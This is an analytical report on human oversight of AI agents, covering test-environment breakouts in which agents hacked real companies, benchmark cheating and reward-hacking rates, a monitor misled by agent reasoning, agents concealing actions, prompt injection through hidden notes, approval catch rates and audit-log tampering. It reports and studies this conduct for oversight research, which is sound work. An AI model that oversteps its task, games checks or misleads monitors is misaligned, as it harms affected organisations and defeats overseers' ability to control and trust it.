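Both diagnoses seem partly right. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four intrusions, but a careful human tester in the same environment would probably have stopped much earlier. False beliefs about internet access can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions online.

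Other developers have had similar failures. According to Information Age, Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, *The Indian Express*, 2026).

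Having a person confirm each action probably would not have stopped the Claude incidents. The reviewer would have been someone at Anthropic or Irregular who also believed the test was sealed, and publishing a malicious package is a plausible move in a simulated attack. The sequence of actions was more revealing. Mythos 5 looked for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and then for money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks these steps would probably have alerted a human participant. But the run had about 1,880 actions, and reading them at thirty seconds each would have taken almost 16 hours.

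The agent's explanations could also have misled a reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. Anthropic didn't run this comparison with people, but a person who approves actions on the strength of the agent's own account could make the same mistake. (The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked many of the actions in two of the three incidents that Anthropic tested.)

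The timing of human input also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. If a person only approves a plan at the start of a day-long run, the agent may therefore stop following the plan's limits long before it reaches a risky step.

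Letting the agents contact a person might have helped more than approval requests. After its target became unreachable, the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its task, but the abort command didn't work. Anthropic later reran the research model from around the point where it lost its target, and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns in every rerun. In both incidents, a person who answered "the target is down, so stop" could probably have prevented the intrusion.

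The agents' actions were traceable, but nobody read the records in time. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Complete transcripts later let Anthropic identify the victims, rerun the decisive moments and correct its own diagnosis. Its July mistake shows that a log of an agent's actions is better evidence than the reasons the agent gives for them. When the set-up is wrong, the records also need checking by a person or system that doesn't rely on the operators' assumptions, such as a monitor that looks for any traffic to the outside world.

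### How often agents cheat

Incidents show what agents can do but give little evidence of how often they do it. One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

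Each scenario gives the agent an opportunity to cheat, which many real tasks don't, so a user should expect lower rates on an average day. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many real tasks do, but suppose, as a guess, that it is one in 100 and that a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day. At the 0.8% rate, an agent would cheat about once every twelve days, and at the 62.8% rate, about six times a day. The test is better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will cheat, and the differences are so large that choosing another model could prevent more cheating than adding a reviewer.

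An average cheating rate of 8% could mean that an agent cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company that knew which tasks led to cheating could require confirmation only for those.

In Anthropic's own simulations, the rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs that imitated the capture-the-flag incidents, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In coding and data tasks that an agent couldn't finish without breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. The simulation software is designed to provoke misbehaviour, which probably inflates these rates. In the capture-the-flag runs, the models caused severe harm only after concluding, correctly, that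 the situation was at least partly fake. This is only limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 had also concluded this about the real internet.

Tests of single agents may underestimate how often agents cheat when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. This suggests that when a person confirms agents' actions, refusing one agent's request may not be enough if other agents can still read it.

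User complaints give a rough idea of how severe the harm is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI model sorted by type and harm. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out tasks that went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a stricter standard and lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent that conceals its actions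 is unlikely to describe them accurately in an approval request, so in these cases the software has to generate the request from the command itself.

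## How well people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

The calculations above assumed that a reviewer with a short list of risky actions would catch 60% of the harmful ones. In August 2026, Anthropic found that people approving a coding agent's requests one by one caught 13.6%. The company published the figure to explain why it was making an automated check the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

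### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

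People refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 14%. Anthropic's automated check, which is an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed 6 that people had refused.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
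| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the software could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the person to the software would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Even a weak second reviewer should add more than that if the two make unrelated mistakes. People would then have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the software missed, which is about 16. They refused 6, or 5%. The commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people as well. (With so few commands, the true share could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%.)

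For the company with 1,000 actions a day and $1 of expected harm per action, reviewing every action at a 13.6% catch rate prevents $136 of harm a day. At thirty seconds per action, the review costs $500 a day. If the reviewer clicks through in three seconds and still catches 13.6%, it costs only $50, so even careless approval can be worthwhile when nothing else checks the agent. If the automated check runs first, the same careless approval prevents less than $6 of additional harm a day.

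The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the software's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after many routine ones. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low average, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start.

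The setting may explain some of that. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if a command wrecked the test environment. Developers with months of unsaved work on the machine might read more carefully. But other features of the study would have helped the testers catch the command. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the command was obviously dangerous. Many real mistakes are less obvious, such as a deletion that fits a plausible reading of the user's instruction.

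The planted command was also unrelated to the work in progress. This may have helped the software in particular, since it compares each action with what the user asked for. Each tester saw only one such command, so the study can't show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next.

The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to what a developer would catch on a real project. Still, developers would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers caught to match the software. The programmer Simon Willison found the comparison believable and agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the software still let through 11% of the commands.

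### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, which Anthropic regards as a sign that many of them click reflexively. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because if one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. The planted commands are much better evidence that people aren't reading what they approve.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Claude presents a plan once, before starting the work, and the user probably has an opinion about what it proposes. Users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions. It does show that people are willing to read an agent's proposals and reject them.

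Anthropic also compared the two systems in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 or above includes deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check.

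These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag one kind of session more readily than the other. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions under each system, and each system let through serious harm in 63 of them. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was equal. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates needed to rule this out. Users also choose their own mode, and they may switch to manual approval when a job is dangerous, such as changing a live database.

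Using a model as the grader could also favour the automated check. If the grader and the check overlook the same kinds of harm, the grader won't count that harm in the automated sessions, but it will still count harm in the manual sessions that the check would have blocked. The field comparison therefore agrees with the experiment, but would be weak evidence without it.

### Independent studies

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured much higher catch rates than Anthropic did, though under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks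 to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only if they know what went into the file.

Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
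| The exact details of the command | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be due to chance, since the plausible range for this effect runs from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse.

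People who expect half of all requests to be harmful are bound to be suspicious, and this leads them to refuse harmless requests too. Suppose a reviewer still caught 76% of harmful requests and refused 14% of harmless ones at a company with 1,000 requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful. The reviewer would refuse about 140 harmless requests a day and stop a harmful one about every 13 days. Few people would keep refusing that many requests, and Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

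*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action, described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and took about eight seconds per decision.

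This is not quite a catch rate either, because going beyond the task isn't always harmful. In that group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away.

Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. A rule of "never" would have blocked these actions without asking. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. People who were asked to approve each action individually allowed only 40%. Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group alone, so the groups may differ slightly. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that letting people write their own rules will make them stricter.

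An attacker can also turn the agent against its user. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with an agent that the researchers had manipulated, for example through a note hidden in a résumé. When the only warning was a fixed disclaimer, the detection rate was 8.6%. Alerts that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than others, apparently because they judged the quality of the agent's output but trusted how it worked without checking.

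### Why people miss things

Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to Bainbridge's irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine work that kept people skilled and informed, and leaves them to watch for rare failures.

People approve harmful actions for several reasons, some of which take longer to develop than others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first decision. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which models how people lose skills to AI, cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical scans gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% of the time when given a misleading AI suggestion. An approval request is also a suggestion, because the person sees that the agent has chosen the command before forming their own view of it.

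However, people don't always defer to the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

People also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on and what it implies, over the course of a task. An employee who sorts through the storage buckets by hand will probably come across the invoices, but one who gets a deletion request after the agent has worked alone for an hour has to reconstruct what the agent found.

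People may miss faults in an agent's work and still feel confident in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled Python programmers caught more faults, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

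Seeing the agent fail made the programmers more careful, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a fault the checks exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the effect is real, seeing one failure a month will do little to keep a reviewer alert. However, the samples are very small, and the study concerned finished code instead of requests for permission.

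Skill fades more slowly. In the model in *The Institutional Window*, a person learns from the failures they work through and forgets when they leave cases to the AI. To keep their skill from declining, they must actively work on at least this share of cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much the person learns from a failure, and γ is how much skill they lose when they leave a case to the AI. Suppose the person learns ten times as much from a failure as they lose by leaving a case to the AI. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, they have to work actively on half of all cases to maintain their skill. At a 1% failure rate, the share rises to 91%, so the AI saves little time. The model assumes people learn only from failures. If they also learn something from checking correct work, they need less practice, but the required share still rises as the AI improves.

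There is little evidence that this has already happened with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. It covers 11,429 reviews and follows some reviewers for almost six months. A rising approval rate alone could also mean that the agents improved or that reviewers learned which mistakes to expect. Anthropic's sessions were too short to show whether reviewers' skill fades.

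*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be chance. Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents doesn't seem to help much either. Of the developers who knew of such problems, 70% often approved without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

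Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also reported approving more without close review. This counts against the argument for more confirmation, since the people who delegate the most pay the least attention to the requests. These are self-reports, though, and developers who admit to careless approval may just be more candid than their colleagues.

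### How careless approvals could shape the agent

Mitchell and colleagues' thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how careless approvals could make the agent itself harder to oversee.

1. A tired user approves plans and actions without examining them.
2. The developer records the approvals as signs that the agent did well.
3. Training on those signs favours whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim.
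4. The next version gives users less reason to stop and think, and they approve even more readily.

This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers train agents to win approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the work. A related danger is that an agent learns which failures people tend to notice and hides its mistakes from them.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one and don't show that it has occurred in a deployed agent. It also depends on how developers use approvals, since a company that trains on independent tests of the finished work would weaken the second step. A developer could look for the loop by planting faults in plans. If users approved more of each new version's plans but caught fewer of the planted faults, the agent would be getting better at winning approval for faulty plans.

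Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the developers who build agents and for the organisations that use them. Developers can reduce the number of decisions users face by grouping related actions into one batch for review and letting software verify whatever needs no judgement. They can also encourage users to think about each decision by having the software ask for their view before it shows the agent's, or ask at a risky moment what assumption their approval depends on.

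Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also assign reviews to people who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved, and drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading. To test whether these measures work, they can track whether review times shrink as tasks get harder, and plant known errors to see who catches them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or retrain.

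These proposals draw on research into automation generally, and the paper doesn't test them on agents. Many would be hard for a developer working alone, who is both reviewer and beneficiary. Tracking reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know they're being timed may just leave each request open for an extra ten seconds. Planting errors is the most promising proposal because it directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

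### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

Wharton business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have modelled what an employer must pay people to look for an AI's errors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, they found that the rarer the errors, the more it costs to motivate someone to look for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose careful reading takes a reviewer 25 cents' worth of effort per request and raises the share of errors caught from zero to 60%. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. Careful reading changes the result only when the agent errs and the reviewer catches the error, so it raises the expected bonus by 0.6 × p × the bonus, where p is the agent's error rate. To make the effort worthwhile, the bonus has to be about $42 if the agent errs once in 100 requests,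 and almost $4,200 if it errs once in 10,000. The employer would pay it on nearly every request, because nearly every result is right even without careful reading.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort. Under any rule where pay depends only on the number of correct results and increases with it, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although their lower bound for these rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

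Fining reviewers for missed errors would also require a fine of about $4,200 in this example. Few employees could accept that risk for one careless click, even though fines look cheaper because reviewers would rarely have to pay them.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, an employer in this position may reasonably delay the AI, do without the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people attentive. Dell'Acqua reached a similar conclusion in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using a model of human effort in which a better algorithm can make the combined results of person and algorithm worse because people stop paying attention.

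Planted errors get around the problem. Suppose the employer replaces 2% of requests with known bad ones and pays $21 for each that the reviewer catches. A careful reviewer then earns about 25 cents per request on average, enough to cover the effort, and the agent's own error rate no longer matters. Yin and colleagues give the general condition, which for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk is

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

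where ρ is the share of planted errors and b is the bonus. On the left, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the catch rate, and on the right, c′(e) is what that effort costs. The error rate p doesn't appear.

Testing reviewers with planted requests works only if they can't tell them from real ones. For agents, the software must also stop a planted action from running if someone approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for any firm that claims a person controls its agent. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people refuse. If approval has become a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy specifies.

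The Wharton model fits hired reviewers better than developers who approve their own agent's actions. Developers suffer the loss themselves, so they don't need to be paid to review carefully. But as errors get rarer, developers may sensibly stop reading requests where a mistake would do little harm, and then, out of habit, fail to read one that could delete the database.

### Bad requests or poor judgement?

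One objection to these findings is that they reflect badly designed requests and are weak evidence about human judgement. The usual request is indeed badly designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, which the user can't discover by reading the command more carefully.

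Better approval requests help people catch more harmful actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, including exact details, the original instruction and a log raised the catch rate from 45% to 68%. Li and colleagues found that interrupting alerts raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, where checking was easy, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel-planning task, where people had to compare many details. A good request therefore has to make the check easy as well as alert people that one is needed.

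But some improvements backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's steps that was meant to help people find errors. The new display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Green check marks beside requirements that the agent hadn't met may have contributed. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiment, many people who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as proof of a careful system.

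More informative requests also take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fuller screens took people about twice as long as the basic one. Someone who gets a hundred such requests a day has more reason to skim, so reviewers with better screens may also need to get fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but add that no interface can make up for long sessions or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

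The reply is right about the single-line command. The 13.6% measures what people catch with ordinary prompts in a long stream, not the limit of human judgement. But in the studies with much better results, 39% to 50% of requests contained harmful or unwanted actions. A fair test would combine the two designs by using the best available screen and planting one dangerous request among several hundred. It should also include commands that the automated check misses, since those are the ones a person is needed to catch.

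The rarity of harmful actions would remain a problem even if reviewers saw far fewer requests. In the earlier example, reviewing the 20 riskiest actions each day, which carried 80% of the expected harm, cost $100 and prevented $480 of harm at a 60% catch rate. If every harmful action costs the same, one in 250 of those requests is harmful, and the reviewer sees one about every twelve days. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review prevents $109 of harm a day and barely pays for itself. At 5%, it prevents $40, less than it costs. A company that relies on such a review needs to know its own reviewers' catch rate, and it could find out within a few months by planting one harmful test request a day.

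## Records that show what an agent did and who authorised it

If reviewers miss many harmful actions, people will often learn of mistakes only after they happen. They then need records to work out what went wrong and what they can still repair. Software can write these records while the agent works, but someone has to decide beforehand what to record.

### An agent pays the wrong account

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay a paper supplier's $8,400 invoice. The agent reads the invoice, asks the manager to approve the payment and sends the money. Three weeks later, the supplier calls to say the payment hasn't arrived. The company's software has kept seven records.

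| Record | Contents | What the company can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay the paper supplier's March invoice", from the manager's login at 10:02 | Whether anyone asked for this payment |
| Identity and permissions | Payment agent 14, which may pay listed suppliers up to $10,000 | Which agent acted, and whether it had permission |
| State beforehand | Invoice unpaid; supplier list gives an account ending in 2207 | Whether the company's information was already wrong |
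| Approval | The manager accepted $8,400 to an account ending in 9915 at 10:06 | What exactly a person agreed to |
| Action | Transfer of $8,400 to the account ending in 9915 at 10:07 | Whether the agent did what the person approved |
| Observed effect | The bank's reference number and confirmation of the transfer | Where the money went |
| Way to reverse it | The bank's recall procedure and its deadline | Whether the company can still get the money back |

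The approval and the transfer both show account 9915, so the agent sent what the manager approved. The supplier list shows 2207, so the error came before the approval. The agent probably took the number from the invoice, which may be forged, and a saved copy of the invoice would settle the question. If the manager had approved 2207, the company would look for a fault between approval and payment. If the supplier list had shown 9915, the company would ask who had changed it.

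This comparison works only if the approval specifies the exact account. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* recommend that each approval cover one exact action, work only once and expire quickly (after 15 minutes in their example). Just before acting, the software checks that the facts the approver relied on are still true. If they have changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

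A confirmation in a chat window is weaker evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The email broke the company's policy, even though the user may well have meant to send it. Similarly, a logged "yes" to the invoice would show that someone clicked, but not which account number they accepted.

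### Why one log is not enough

The program that runs an agent usually writes the agent's log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program itself. Logs can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved incomplete logs in 19 of 28 test runs with one model. For example, when the model sent several commands at once, the program rejected them and logged neither the commands nor the rejection.

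*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits become visible. But a hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues made a program write false records in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed the check every time.

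Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records either. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records and gave every record to three people. At least two of the three readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals as altered. Comparing each log with a second one kept outside the program worked far better. In one test, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second log mainly covered messages between the program and the model, so a company would need another source to check effects in the outside world, such as the bank statement for the invoice.

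Zhao proves, under simplified assumptions, that a company can't use its agent's log alone to show that every payment had approval. If the log omitted an unapproved payment, the remaining entries would look the same as if that payment had never happened. Showing that a payment lacked approval is easier, because it takes only one payment on the bank statement with no match in a complete list of approvals.

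### When an agent passes work to another agent

Suppose the company's agent passes the transfer to a second agent run by a payment firm. The chain of authority then goes from the manager to the first agent to the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording both agents' identities, the permissions used, the outcome and an identifier for the task that led to the current one. An investigator can follow these identifiers back from the transfer to the manager's instruction.

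*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that permissions should also narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The first agent may pay any listed supplier up to $10,000, but it should authorise the second agent only to send $8,400 to one account. If the second agent then pays someone else, the record shows that it exceeded its authority.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user. A bank could demand the identifier before a large transfer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses such identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could link to an "agent card" that names the user and developer and lists the agent's tools and past incidents.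 Detailed logs can reveal a great deal about the people an agent works for, so Chan and colleagues argue that the amount of detail should depend on the risk.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent's identifier from "identity binding", which links the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. They compare this to licence plates, which link cars to drivers. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and reveal it in a dispute. They also propose certificates for properties such as which tools an agent can use, but warn that certifiers can fail. They cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TrustARC, then called TRUSTe, were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

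Payment companies have since built some of this. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate tied to the transaction's contents, and returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have standardised how agents complete purchases.

Longer chains of agents remain harder to trace. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user in another, handles a single handover well but not a chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes newer designs, including one that can cancel a single handover without cutting off a shared agent from those who have another valid route to it. The minimum log contents in a 2026 draft internet standard, which Zhao examined, include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A payment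 log could therefore meet that minimum without showing where the money went.

Records often fail to identify who took an action because several users share a login. If two agents and a clerk all use the same one, the bank's log can't show which of them sent the money. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations relied on shared accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under people's identities. In another of the Alliance's surveys, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all their environments. Companies that sell identity software commissioned both surveys and had an interest in alarming results.

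Giving every agent its own identity isn't enough to show who authorised its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that each agent in a chain can have a valid identity even though nobody has kept the link to the person who authorised the task. The bank would then know that a genuine payment agent sent the $8,400, but not on whose behalf.

The records may also be spread across several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping them consistent. When two companies' agents interact on the open internet, there may be no such operator, so the companies would need to agree in advance on common task identifiers and on who may see which records after an incident.

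### What records can and cannot do

Records are most directly useful for fixing mistakes. With the bank's reference number and the recall deadline, the company can try to get its $8,400 back. Chan and colleagues propose standard procedures for undoing agents' actions, which they call rollbacks. They warn that easy rollbacks could make users less careful, because someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. One remedy is to offer rollbacks through insurance, with a premium or deductible so that users still pay part of the cost. Insurers could set prices using records of how often people reject a given agent's actions.

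If the records show that the agent copies account numbers from invoices, the company can also change the instructions for every agent that pays bills. Reporting the incident would let other companies make the same change before they lose money.

Blaming or deterring anyone for an agent's actions requires a link to a person or organisation. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Suppose a fraudster makes $10,000 from each scam and faces a $50,000 penalty if caught. The scam is profitable on average if the chance of being traced is below 20%, so better records could deter it by raising that chance. But identifiers offer little help to victims who never deal with the agent, such as the target of a hacker who used an agent to write an attack.

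Records can't prevent the first irreversible loss. If a thief empties the account ten minutes after the transfer, the company may learn what happened but never recover the money. Shavit and colleagues describe keeping a ledger of an agent's actions as a lighter measure than requiring approval. They add that actions people can only review afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

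### Complete logs and misleading explanations

A complete log can still be very hard to understand. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 publication by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. An investigator who wanted to know why one agent accepted another's answer would have to read through the log, and it might not contain the reason.

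Asking the agent is quicker but unreliable. The payment agent might say it checked the account against the supplier list, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, so it can be coherent and still false. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that agents asked to justify their past behaviour would probably make up reasons. The reasoning a model writes while working can also mislead, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. An investigator should therefore check the log to see whether the agent opened the supplier list.

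### How a biology lab audits its agents

To study how people audit agents, Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology lab where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously. Passi and Singh observed this work and discussed it with the team.

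In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic test. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

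The researcher also used simple graphs to check an agent's work. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on a graph of their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It also misses some errors. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looks plausible.

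The team disagreed about how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. If the instructions were detailed, a good result might show only that the scientists had already solved the problem. This is another reason to keep the exact instructions, since an auditor can't otherwise tell whether the agent or its user chose a faulty method.

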